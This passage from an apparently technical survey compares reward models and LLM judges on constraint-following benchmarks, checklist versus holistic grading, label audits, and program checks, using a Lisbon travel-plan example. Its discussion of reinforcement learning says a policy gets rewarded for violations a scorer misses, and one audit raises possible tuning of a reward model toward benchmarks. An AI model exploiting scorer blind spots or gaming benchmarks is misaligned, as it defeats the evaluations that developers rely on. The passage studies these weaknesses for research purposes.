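where c_k is now the benchmark's label for constraint k. The better response must do at least as well on every constraint. By this definition the two Lisbon plans are not comparable, because A wins on tone while B wins on the count and the budget. A third plan that met all five requirements would beat both. The benchmark therefore avoids the question of how much a friendly tone is worth, and any average with positive weights would order every pair correctly if its verdicts were right.

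Annotators also removed pairs in which the responses differed greatly in style or writing quality, or in which the response that broke more constraints was better written. They kept 9,145 pairs, 71.2% of the candidates. This makes the test easier than the Lisbon case in one respect, since the response that breaks more constraints is rarely the better written one.

The ranking measure is Kendall's correlation, roughly the share of pairs a scorer orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random guessing averages 0. The table gives results for two tasks. In the per-constraint task, a human or an LLM judge decides whether a response meets each checklist item, and the score is the share of items met. In the overall task, LLM judges compare responses in pairs without a checklist, and a rating system like the one used in chess turns the results into a ranking.

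| Scorer | F1 for violations | Per constraint, all instructions | Overall, all instructions | Per constraint, single requests | Overall, single requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.744 | 0.755 | – | 0.789 | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 | – | 0.639 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.561 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.531 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.429 | 0.359 |
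| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 0.359 | 0.397 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.336 | 0.285 | 0.129 | 0.244 | 0.189 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 | 0.202 | 0.098 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.251 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.149 | 0.052 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (reward model) | – | – | 0.133 | – | 0.153 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | – | – | 0.124 | – | 0.109 |

Of the eight dedicated reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B has the highest average score, 0.133, which corresponds to ordering about 57% of pairs correctly. Since the two responses in a pair come from the same writer and are similar in quality, this is close to guessing on the constraint itself.

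The gap between 0.133 and the human 0.755 overstates the weakness of reward models, because the humans had the checklist and the reward models did not. Comparing reward models with LLM judges on the overall task is fairer. Gemini-3-Flash scores 0.513 on that task, but it can compare two responses side by side, while a standard reward model scores each one alone. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B have the same advantage and still score below the best reward models.

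### How many violations the judges catch

A judge that marks everything as met would look respectable on plain accuracy, because 74.6% of the constraints in the benchmark are met. Wen and colleagues therefore report a separate F1 score for violations:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of reported violations that are real, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge reports. A judge that never reports a violation gets an F1 of 0 on violations, but it would get about 0.85 on met constraints if all the labels were pooled. Qwen-2.5-72B scores 0.840 on met constraints, so that high score is little evidence that it can tell met constraints from broken ones.

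If we treat the published averages as if they came from one pool of labels, the two F1 scores imply that Gemini-3-Pro catches about 60% of violations, Qwen-2.5-72B about 17%, and the human baseline about 68%. These estimates are rough because the paper computes the scores for each example and then averages them. Still, they suggest that the Lisbon calculation above, in which the judge missed half of the violations, was not especially pessimistic.

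People who had not helped make the labels still disagreed with them fairly often, even with a checklist. Some of the gap between a judge's score and a perfect score therefore comes from constraints on which careful readers differ.

### Separate verdicts and overall comparisons

All nine LLM judges that did both tasks ranked responses better when they judged each constraint separately than when they compared responses overall. The gain was small for the strongest judges (0.059 for Gemini-3-Flash) and larger for weaker ones (0.184 for Llama-3.3-70B).

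The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of item-by-item scoring, because the judge receives a hand-corrected checklist in the per-constraint task but has to find the constraints itself in the overall task. Wen and colleagues suggest that finding them is the main difficulty, and the results by type of instruction support this. On single requests, where the constraints are all in one place, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better with overall comparisons, and GPT-5-mini did equally well either way. The large gains from per-constraint verdicts came in conversations and system prompts. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the correlation on system-prompt instructions was 0.415 with per-constraint verdicts and 0.208 without them.

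These results don't show that separate verdicts help a strong judge catch more violations on a request like the Lisbon one. To test that, researchers have to give the judge the same checklist in both conditions and change only the grading format.

Reasoning before answering helped in both tasks. Without its reasoning mode, GLM-4.6 fell from 0.422 to 0.284 on the per-constraint task and from 0.270 to 0.253 on the overall one. A majority vote over five verdicts raised GLM-4.6's per-constraint correlation to 0.484. Voting doesn't help when a judge misses the same violation every time, however, and it raised Qwen-3-32B's correlation only from 0.285 to 0.296.

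### Which constraints are hard to check

Wen and colleagues sorted constraints into seven categories and found that judges generally did better on numerical and format constraints than on constraints about style or situation, such as suiting a particular social setting. Noisy labels could explain part of this gap, since annotators are more likely to disagree about style than about a word count, and their disagreement lowers every scorer's measured performance. But judges also fell furthest behind the human baseline on style and situation constraints, and that baseline was scored against the same labels.

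This breakdown covers only LLM judges that are given a checklist. A checklist question such as "Does the response list exactly five activities?" makes the need to count explicit. Preference-trained models don't give verdicts on individual constraints, so the study has no equivalent breakdown for them, and their pattern of errors may well be different. The result is therefore evidence against the general claim that scorers are bad at counting, but it doesn't show how well a learned score reflects counted constraints.

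Judges were also worse at checking chains, where one requirement follows from another, and conditional choices than single constraints or simple lists. Their rankings became less accurate as the number of constraints rose and when stronger models had written the responses. Wen and colleagues attribute the second drop to better responses differing less from one another, which a developer should also expect late in training. The judges in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better on the same items.

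### One compliant response among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a subset that tests a single constraint per item. Each of its 160 items takes a real user's question and adds a requirement, such as "Answer without the letter u" or an emoji at the end of every sentence. Each item has four responses, and a program checks that only one meets the requirement. A scorer gets the item right if it gives that response the highest score, so guessing would get 25%.

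All four responses to a question come from the same model. If they came from different models, a weak model's response that follows the constraint might be worse overall than a strong model's response that breaks it, and the request doesn't settle which should win. Malik and colleagues also dropped the harshest constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because obeying them ruined the writing.

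Using the same model to write all the responses to a prompt removes another source of bias. In a separate test on 977 prompts and eight writer models, the team found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. If the compliant response came from one model and the others from another, a reward model could pick the right or wrong response because of which model wrote it.

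| Scorer | Precise instruction following (%) | Average over six subsets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| LMUnit Qwen 72B (LLM judge) | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3 8B | 50.0 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 44.4 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 41.9 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 41.9 | 76.1 |
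| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 35.0 | 72.5 |

This subset was the hardest of the six for all 21 top-scoring models the paper lists. The older reward models on the list, including earlier Skywork versions and those the team trained, score between 35.0% and 45.0%. The V2 series came out after the first version of the benchmark, and its best model raised the top score to 66.3%. The paper's introduction still puts leading models below 40% on this subset, which is true of only three of the 21.

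The team's own training runs give some support to the account of learned scores above. With the same preference data, a reward model built on Llama 70B Instruct scored an average of 3.3 points higher across the benchmark than one built on the 8B version, but 2.5 points lower on precise instruction following. A second pair of models showed the same pattern. With 160 items, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, so the runs don't show that larger networks are worse at following precise instructions. Still, the larger networks didn't help much, as one would expect if the training pairs rarely reward exact compliance.

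### When the label is wrong

A benchmark can only test detection if its labels are right. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined 20,986 items from several benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. (Land also worked on *RewardBench 2*.) Their statistical model is a relative of the one that Yazdani and colleagues use for rewards. The probability that a model of ability θ agrees with the label on item i is

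$$P_i(\theta) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta - b_i)\big)$$

where a_i and b_i are again discrimination and difficulty, c_i is the rate of agreement among very weak models, and d_i is the rate among very strong ones. For each item they fit the curve twice, once with d_i fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. If the second curve fits better, agreement with the label falls as ability rises, and they flag the item as probably mislabelled.

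They flagged 23 of the 112 precise-instruction items in their data, or 21%, the second-highest rate among 32 subsets. Across all the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. A common cause is a construction rule that labels a response correct because it satisfies the checking program, even when a rejected response better does what the user evidently wanted. Labels can also depend on format when neither response follows the required format. In an item from JudgeBench, another of the audited benchmarks, the solver must repeat the letter of its answer five times. Both responses solve the problem, but the one labelled better omits the letter and the other repeats it eight times.

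The 21% is not a measured error rate, however, because the method assumes that stronger models are more likely to agree with a correct label. Land and Bikel acknowledge that this assumption fails when strong models converge on an attractive wrong answer, which could plausibly happen with precise constraints. If capable judges overlook a forbidden letter and choose the best-written response, the method flags the program's label even though it is right. Flagged items need to be checked again, since some may be the missed violations that the benchmark is meant to find.

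The audit also gives reason to doubt the best score in the table. Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B agreed with the label on 78% of flagged items across the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. If the same rates apply to the precise-instruction subset, this agreement would add about 8 percentage points to the model's score there, or half of its lead over the next-best scorer that is not an LLM judge. Land and Bikel suggest that the training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that the developers tuned the model towards them, but the data is not public and the answers alone are not enough to tell.

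The same model scored only 0.133 on IF-RewardBench, barely above the 0.124 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2, which trails it by 24 points on precise instruction following. This is evidence against the more favourable explanation, that the model agrees with the checking programs because it detects constraints that others miss. A general ability to detect violations should have carried over better, though the comparison isn't conclusive because the benchmarks differ in their constraints and measures.

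### Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem

Another way to test a scorer is to keep the response fixed and change the request. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, did this with reward models for mathematics. These models learn from solutions marked right or wrong to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so they are not preference-trained in the sense used here.

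The researchers sampled 32 solutions for each problem in four sets of mathematics questions. They then replaced the numbers in the question with random ones, swapped in a different question, or removed the question, and measured how much the reward changed. Randomizing the numbers changed the reward most, especially on GSM8K, a set of short word problems, and removing the question changed it least. When a small reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, its choices averaged 66.5% accuracy with the question and 66.1% without it.

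Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent without really assessing whether it answers the question. The result for missing questions fits that reading. The result for changed numbers is harder to interpret, because a solution to the old problem is usually wrong for the new one, so even a perfect grader would change its score. It does show that these models compare figures in the question with figures in the solution, possibly by simple matching. In the Lisbon case, matching would catch a plan that states its limit as 400 euros, but not one that repeats the 300-euro limit and lists activities costing 340. Every test used mathematics problems with worked solutions, so the findings don't establish how a reward model treats a budget or an item count in ordinary writing.

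### From fixed responses to training

In all of these tests, the scorer judges responses that someone else has already written. Developers use scorers in a similar way to pick the best of several samples, and benchmark results predict performance on this task fairly well. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the average benchmark score and the quality of the answers each model picked from 16 candidates. Wen and colleagues had 15 judges choose among eight responses to each of 300 new instructions, and their benchmark was better than earlier ones at predicting how many constraints the chosen responses met.

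Reinforcement learning differs because the policy keeps writing new responses and gets rewarded for violations that the scorer misses. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 different reward models, using proximal policy optimization, an older relative of GRPO. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine general tasks. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 raised its average to between 59.5 and 60.7, with no clear advantage for the higher-scoring ones. The three with the lowest benchmark scores (42.0, 21.9 and 6.1) produced lower averages of 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, though only the last made the policy worse than it was at the start. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the average only to 54.5. It was built on a different language model from the policy, and the two other reward models built on that language model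 also did poorly.

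## Experiments comparing one overall verdict with item-by-item verdicts

To test whether item-by-item scoring catches more violations, researchers have to grade the same responses both ways and compare the results with trusted labels. IF-RewardBench gave judges a checklist only when they graded constraint by constraint, so its comparison doesn't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the grading format. Other experiments isolate the grading format better, although several also change something else.

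### Ranking responses by the number of constraints met

In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) compared a preference-trained reward model with one that judges a single constraint at a time. They labelled 50 groups by hand. Each group pairs an instruction that has five constraints with five responses. One response meets one constraint, another meets two, and so on up to five. A perfect scorer would rank the responses by how many constraints they meet.

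The preference-trained model uses the Bradley–Terry loss. The per-constraint model estimates the probability that a response meets a single constraint, and the response's score is the average of these probabilities. Ren and colleagues also prompted two language models for a yes/no verdict on each constraint. The third column below converts each correlation into a share of pairs, assuming no ties.

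| Scorer | Kendall's correlation | Pairs in the right order | Seconds per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model, one score | 0.488 | 74% | 0.4 |
| Per-constraint model | 0.612 | 81% | 0.3 |
| IF-Verifier-7B, per constraint | 0.612 | 81% | 7.4 |
| QwQ-32B, per constraint | 0.732 | 87% | 35.7 |

The per-constraint model got about 31 more of the 500 pairs right than the Bradley–Terry model, but the two differ in more than output format. The per-constraint model receives each constraint separately, so it never has to find the constraints in the request. It also learned from labels on single constraints instead of preferences between responses. Ren and colleagues added constraints to an instruction one at a time and generated a response at each step. They counted the response generated just after adding a constraint as meeting it, and the response generated just before as breaking it.

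The target also favors the per-constraint model, because the true ranking is based on the number of constraints met, and averaging correct verdicts reproduces it exactly. If the Bradley–Terry model had learned to weight some constraints more than others, any resulting differences from that ranking would count as errors.

QwQ-32B beat the per-constraint model by about as much as that model beat the Bradley–Terry one. QwQ-32B and the per-constraint model both judge constraints separately, so in this test the choice of judge mattered about as much as whether constraints were judged separately.

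### The same checks in three formats

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, came closer to changing only the format. In their main task, an agent inspects one of 12 simulated cloud systems, each with two planted security problems, and reports what it finds. The test set contains 24 correct reports and 48 with a single flaw (a missing finding, an invented one, a finding about the wrong resource or an overstated impact). The researchers introduced every flaw themselves, so they know which reports should fail.

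For each system, they wrote six checks by hand and gave them to the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in three formats: a yes/no checklist, a single paragraph that the judge read as a whole, and a list where the judge scored each check from 1 to 5 and a report needed at least 4 on every check to pass. They repeated this with 12 checks per system written by Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the percentage of correct reports that passed.

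| Checks | Yes/no checklist | One paragraph | Scores from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, hand-written | 95.8 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Twelve, machine-generated | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

All six combinations caught every flawed report. With two runs over 24 correct reports, the difference between 95.8% and 97.9% is a single verdict. The content of the checks mattered far more than their format. Across three Claude judges, the hand-written checklist passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports, while the machine-generated one passed 0% to 4.2%.

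The generated checks failed good reports because they required things the task had not, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. A report had to pass every check, so one invented requirement was enough to fail it. Under this rule, even reasonable checks can reject many correct reports because their errors add up. If ten checks each independently fail 5% of correct reports, only about 60% of correct reports pass all ten.

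When Asgari and colleagues asked for a free-form verdict without any checks, all three judges passed every correct report, but they also passed most reports with a missing finding (100% for Sonnet, 83.3% for Haiku and 75.0% for Opus). The hand-written checks fixed this whether they were given as a paragraph or a checklist, so the benefit came from telling the judges what to look for, and splitting the verdict into items added no measurable improvement.

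The experiment could not have shown that separate verdicts detect more flaws, because the judges caught every planted flaw in every format. The researchers had written the checks with those flaws in mind. Separate verdicts may still have an advantage on harder items, such as adding up a long list of prices. All the judges also came from one model family.

A general quality scale worked less well than specific checks. On a 1-to-5 scale covering groundedness, completeness and actionability, Sonnet passed 58.3% of the reports with a missing finding when the pass mark was 4 and none when it was 5, but at 5 it also failed almost half of the correct reports. Sonnet had lowered its rating for the omission, but no single pass mark separated the two kinds of report. At a pass mark of 5, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports and Opus passed 79.2%.

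A single overall rating can also easily hide a small deduction for a broken constraint, because judges tend to give similar ratings to responses of different quality. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. Preferred responses nearly always got high ratings, often above 8. Rejected responses scored only slightly lower, and ties were frequent.

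### A dataset where the format did matter

Asgari and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two datasets with human labels. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, some inconsistent with the original. RAGTruth contains answers and news summaries based on source texts, and some of these responses make statements that the sources don't support. Opus wrote one general list of ten checks for each dataset, and Sonnet judged 146 summaries and 160 RAGTruth responses. The table gives the percentage of good responses that the judge passed and the percentage of flawed ones that it caught.

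| Grading | SummEdits, good passed | SummEdits, flawed caught | RAGTruth, good passed | RAGTruth, flawed caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form verdict | 91.1 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 88.1 |
| 3 checks | 86.3 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| 6 checks | 79.5 | 80.8 | 55.6 | 96.2 |
| 10 checks | 76.7 | 83.6 | 41.2 | 95.0 |

The ten-item checklists caught about 7 points more of the flawed responses than a free-form verdict did, but they also rejected many more good responses. The average of the two success rates, for catching flawed responses and accepting good ones, fell from about 84% to 80% on SummEdits and from about 84% to 68% on RAGTruth. The longer lists mostly made the grading stricter without separating good from flawed responses any better.

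RAGTruth is also the exception to the finding that format hardly matters. 41.2% of good responses passed when the ten checks were written as a checklist, compared with 75.0% when they were written as a paragraph. Depending on the run, 21 or 22 of the 40 good answers to questions failed a check against conclusions or generalisations beyond what the source directly supports. Answering a question from several passages takes a little inference, which the human annotators had accepted.

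Asgari and colleagues attribute the difference to the way the verdicts combine. In the checklist, a single "no" fails the response. A judge given the same checks as a paragraph can pass an otherwise faithful answer despite one borderline inference. This tolerance made the judge agree more closely with the annotators on RAGTruth. On a request with a firm limit of 300 euros, the same tolerance could pass an appealing plan that costs 340 euros.

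*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found uneven benefits. It tested judges that consulted a checklist only when their repeated verdicts were inconsistent. The checklist made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 cases when the judges compared two responses. When they scored one response at a time, it made no significant difference for any of the eight judges or six ways of generating checklists.

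### Judging one criterion per request

In the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, the judge always read all the checks together. Sending each check to the judge in its own request separates them more thoroughly. The usual reason for doing this is to avoid the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences the verdict on every item. Psychologists have described this effect in human raters for about a century. The tone of the first Lisbon plan, for example, might lead a judge to mark its budget as met without adding up the prices. The halo effect would be especially harmful to a gate, which opens more often when a judge's errors occur together.

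Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how much it helps to judge each criterion in a separate request. They used 1,021 responses, essays and dialogues from seven benchmarks with human judgements, which gave 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. Three inexpensive judges graded each text twice, once with one criterion per request and once with the whole rubric in a single request that returned a verdict on every criterion. The wording of the criteria stayed the same.

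The researchers grouped the data into nine sets, which gave 27 comparisons. In 16 of them, the two modes were equivalent to within 5 percentage points. Seven were inconclusive, and four showed a difference. Only two differences remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons. Both were gains for the whole-rubric mode on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the judge read the whole rubric at once.

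| Data | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry answers, yes/no) | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| HealthBench (medical replies, yes/no) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| ELLIPSE (essays, rated on levels) | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| All sets except ELLIPSE | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |

The two yes/no sets are the most relevant to checklists, and the two modes were equivalent on them for every judge. On ELLIPSE, the judges rated essays more harshly than people did, and reading the whole rubric made Luna and Gemini somewhat less harsh. This drop in harshness probably explains part of their gain, and it has little to do with noticing violations.

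Sending each item in a separate request instead of the whole rubric at once changed many individual verdicts. Luna's two runs differed on 24.3% of all combinations, Gemini's on 11.6% and DeepSeek's on 22.6%. Part of this is randomness, since repeating the whole-rubric requests on a tenth of the texts changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts, respectively. The remaining changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Separate requests also cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

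The study gives no reason to expect better overall accuracy from separate requests. But accuracy counts missed violations and false alarms together, so separate requests could still reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

Judging each item in a separate request doesn't rule out a halo effect. It stops one verdict from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the whole response each time, so the response's general appeal can affect every verdict. The effect is hard to measure directly because essays that are good in one way tend to be good in others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, therefore measured the correlation between trait scores that remained after a statistical model had accounted for general quality. This correlation averaged 0.26 across judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. When judges and trained humans used the same scoring scheme,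 the audit found no credible evidence that the judges had the stronger halo effect, and it treats the question as unresolved.

### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

A fixed checklist can make different judges agree much more closely. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had judges grade answers to unsolved biomedical research questions, which have no answer key. The judges first scored each answer on a few abstract dimensions. Jeong then had a language model write five to eight specific criteria for each question, which were fixed before grading began. A criterion might require the answer to mention a certain mechanism or to acknowledge that no trial has tested a therapy. The verdict on each criterion is worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and the final score is the weighted average of these verdicts.

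With the frozen checklist, the rank correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. Jeong attributes this to the judges grading against the same criteria instead of each interpreting a vague dimension differently. This consistency is useful for training because a reward that depends heavily on the choice of judge is hard to interpret.

However, two judges can agree and both be wrong, for example if they both overlook the sixth activity in the Lisbon plan. Jeong left the comparison with human experts to later work, so the rise in agreement to 0.82 doesn't show that the scores became more accurate.

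Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges can agree with one another much more than they agree with human labels. They compared the three LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers without writing any text. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, the four judges' average agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the human labels. On the criteria rated on levels, 96.0% of the LLM verdicts on Jev's most confident errors repeated the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Human labels contain errors too, but high agreement between judges can't replace a comparison with those labels.

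### Violations that people found and the judge missed

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) compares an LLM judge's verdicts directly with those of human raters. Its benchmark, DriftBench, contains 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as limits on the resources a study may use. Seven models wrote proposals, in some conditions over six turns in which the user kept asking for more novelty or more components. The judge marked each constraint as satisfied, stretched or violated, and the raters did the same without knowing which model had written the proposal.

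Both the judge and the human raters labelled 486 constraints in 78 proposals. The humans marked 27 as violated, and the judge marked none. If stretched constraints count as well, the humans flagged 61 and the judge 26. The judge therefore caught at most 43% of the constraints the humans flagged, even though it gave a verdict on every one.

Kruthof's overall score for constraint adherence, which runs from 0 to 4, was not much better. In a larger set of 109 proposals, humans found at least one violation in 30. Counting a score of 2 or lower as a violation identified only five of these, although 77 of the other 79 were correctly cleared. The two results are not a fair comparison of the formats, because the sets differ and a cut-off at 2 ignores milder deductions. Most proposals that the judge considered non-compliant under pressure received a 3.

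How severe the verdicts were also depended heavily on the judge and its instructions. GPT-5.4 scored adherence about half a point lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on the same proposals. In a test on proposals from five of the models, a prompt that told the judge to be sceptical moved 87.0% of the non-compliant proposals below 3. In some of the misses, the judge may therefore have noticed the problem but treated it as a stretch rather than a violation.

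High raw agreement can hide this sort of problem. Kruthof wrote programs to check 104 of the 234 constraints, and they agreed with the item-by-item judge in 96.3% of 2,981 comparisons. But Cohen's kappa was only 0.16, because two graders that rarely report a violation will agree nearly all the time by chance.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Three LLM judges agreed with human experts on 89% to 98% of the items that the experts had marked as violated. The judges were generally stricter than the experts and also rejected items that the experts had accepted, so their strictness accounts for part of the high catch rate. Together, the two studies show that item-by-item judges can miss nearly every violation or catch nearly all of them, depending on the task, the judge and how strictly it grades.

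### Three sources of a missed violation

A checklist reward may not drop when a response breaks a constraint, because the checklist omits the constraint, the judge marks it as met, or the formula gives a correct verdict too little effect. Judging each item separately helps with only some of these problems.

Asgari and colleagues showed the effect of missing items by shortening their hand-written list of checks. The judge caught 52.1% of flawed reports with two checks, 74.0% with four, and all of them with six. The share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%. They then added reports that omitted a real security problem the check writers had not anticipated. The six checks caught none of these.

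An open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness caught all the unanticipated omissions. When Opus edited the lists over four rounds, without seeing human labels, it deleted this question as too vague in nearly every system. The catch rate for those omissions fell to 25.0% in one series of revisions and 8.3% in another.

A list built from the wrong text can also leave out a requirement. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. For ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, 200 of the candidates contained only half of those answers, so the correct label was "partially supported". In one design, the judge listed the claims in the candidate and checked each against the reference. In another, it listed the claims in the reference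 and checked whether the candidate covered them. In a third, it gave an overall verdict. The table gives the percentage of incomplete answers that each judge labelled correctly.

| Judge | Checks each claim in the candidate | One overall verdict | Checks each claim in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 46.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5 | 45.5 | 74.5 |

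Item-by-item checking was either the best method or the worst, depending on where the items came from. If a request for a Lisbon plan asks for a free activity and the plan leaves it out, a judge that checks only the plan's claims can confirm every one and miss the omission. To catch it, the judge has to take its items from the request. When the error was a false statement instead, checking the response's claims did as well as an overall verdict or slightly better.

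Zhang made the incomplete answers mechanically, and the labels reflect a strict standard of completeness. When Zhang reread ten of these answers, nine seemed acceptable. The strict standard is still right for a request such as "exactly five activities".

Automatically generated checklists can omit requirements and invent new ones. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) limits this by requiring each item to include a quotation from the part of the task it comes from. It also freezes the list before anyone sees the agent's work. The quotations prevent invented requirements, but they don't guarantee that the list covers the whole task.

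Even with a complete checklist, the score depends on the judge's verdicts. In DriftBench, the clearest example, the constraints were on the list but the judge didn't mark the violations. Adding items doesn't fix this, though a developer can use code instead of the judge to check counts and sums.

A correct verdict on one item may not affect the overall result. Jeong counts a question as solved if the weighted average is at least 0.5, so an answer can fail criteria worth half the total weight and still pass. Changing the formula can have a larger effect than rewriting the checks. On an expanded set of reports, 5.6% of correct reports passed one of the machine-generated lists when a single "no" meant failure, and 69.4% passed when the rule allowed one "no". Three rounds of rewording the checks had left the figure at 5.6%. The more lenient rule compensates for badly chosen checks, but it also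 passes any flawed report that only one check catches.

These sources of error multiply. Suppose that a generated checklist includes the Lisbon budget 90% of the time and that the judge detects 60% of overspends when the item is there. The system then records 54% of overspends. Under an all-or-nothing rule, those 54% get a reward of zero. Under an average of five equally weighted items, each recorded overspend lowers the reward by 0.20, so the expected penalty for exceeding the budget is about 0.11. A perfect list would raise the share of overspends recorded to only 60%, while a perfect judge would raise it to 90%. A developer can work out which to fix from the stored list and separate verdicts, but not from the overall score alone.

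## Checking counts and budgets by program

A developer can check a count or a sum with a program instead of using the judge's verdict. Code doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, but someone still has to translate the request into code, and training will reward whatever the code accepts.

### How well judges count

A language model processes text as tokens, not as letters or list items. The token for "tree" doesn't spell out its two e's, so the model must have learned that fact. This matters in an example from *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), where the request is for two sentences without the letter "e". The response includes "A fox hops near a lone tree", which contains four.

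Counting activities or adding prices is also difficult for a judge that has to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, because it must finish the count or sum before it writes its first token and has nowhere to write a running total. A judge that reasons first can number the activities and add the prices line by line, although it can still skip an item or make a mistake.

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on 653 constraints, which human annotators had labelled as met, partly met or broken. Of these, 555 were met, so a judge that marked everything as met would be right 85.0% of the time. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels, is more informative. Marking everything as met would score about 0.31, and the judges scored between 0.44 and 0.64.

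Lee and colleagues tested four judges both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised macro-F1 by 0.02 to 0.05 for all four, but made three of them less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict at least once in five runs on 2.9% of constraints without reasoning and on 14.1% with it. Only about one in nine constraints was numerical, so these figures reflect the judges' overall performance more than their ability to count.

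*ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test, using only objective constraints on lengths, counts, formats and required words. Human annotators labelled 5,350 constraints and judged 1,843 of them broken, so marking every constraint as met would match the labels 65.6% of the time. Without tools, Qwen3-32B matched them 82.0% of the time, QwQ-32B 86.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 92.3%.

The judges in this test had to write down the value they measured for each item, and the researchers used that value instead of the judge's verdict whenever the two conflicted. With this procedure, QwQ-32B reached a ranking correlation of 0.494 on IF-RewardBench, compared with 0.356 in Wen and colleagues' original benchmark study, where judges gave a yes/no judgement on each constraint. The procedure may have helped, but the prompts may also have differed in other ways.

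Code can do part of the work of checking counts, which is the reason to treat them separately. Counting isn't necessarily what judges do worst, as the IF-RewardBench results by category showed.

### A program check, step by step

IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, established the use of code to check whether a response follows instructions. It uses only requirements that a short program can check, such as writing more than 200 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. Wen and colleagues note in *ScopeIF* that IFEval has 25 categories of constraint, most of which apply to the whole response. Its scores include the share of individual constraints that a model meets and the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint. Each score has a strict version and a loose one, which applies fixed clean-up rules to the response before checking it.

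A program that checks a plan for "exactly five activities" and "at most 300 euros" first has to find the activities. If the plan groups five activities under Saturday and Sunday, with two bullets of practical details under each activity, code that counts every bullet finds 17 items, and code that counts only top-level bullets finds two. The code has to count the middle level to get five. Another plan may use a table or ordinary paragraphs, so code written for one layout can fail on another.

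The developer then has to decide what counts as one activity. "Lunch at the market, then a walk to the castle" could be one activity or two. A sixth suggestion marked "optional, if you have time" might break the constraint or be a harmless extra. More careful parsing can't settle these cases, because the request doesn't specify how to count them.

To check the budget, the code has to find the price of each activity and convert it to a cost for two people. The table shows how large the errors can be if the code simply takes the first number in each line.

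| Line in the plan | First number | Cost for two, in euros |
|---|---|---|
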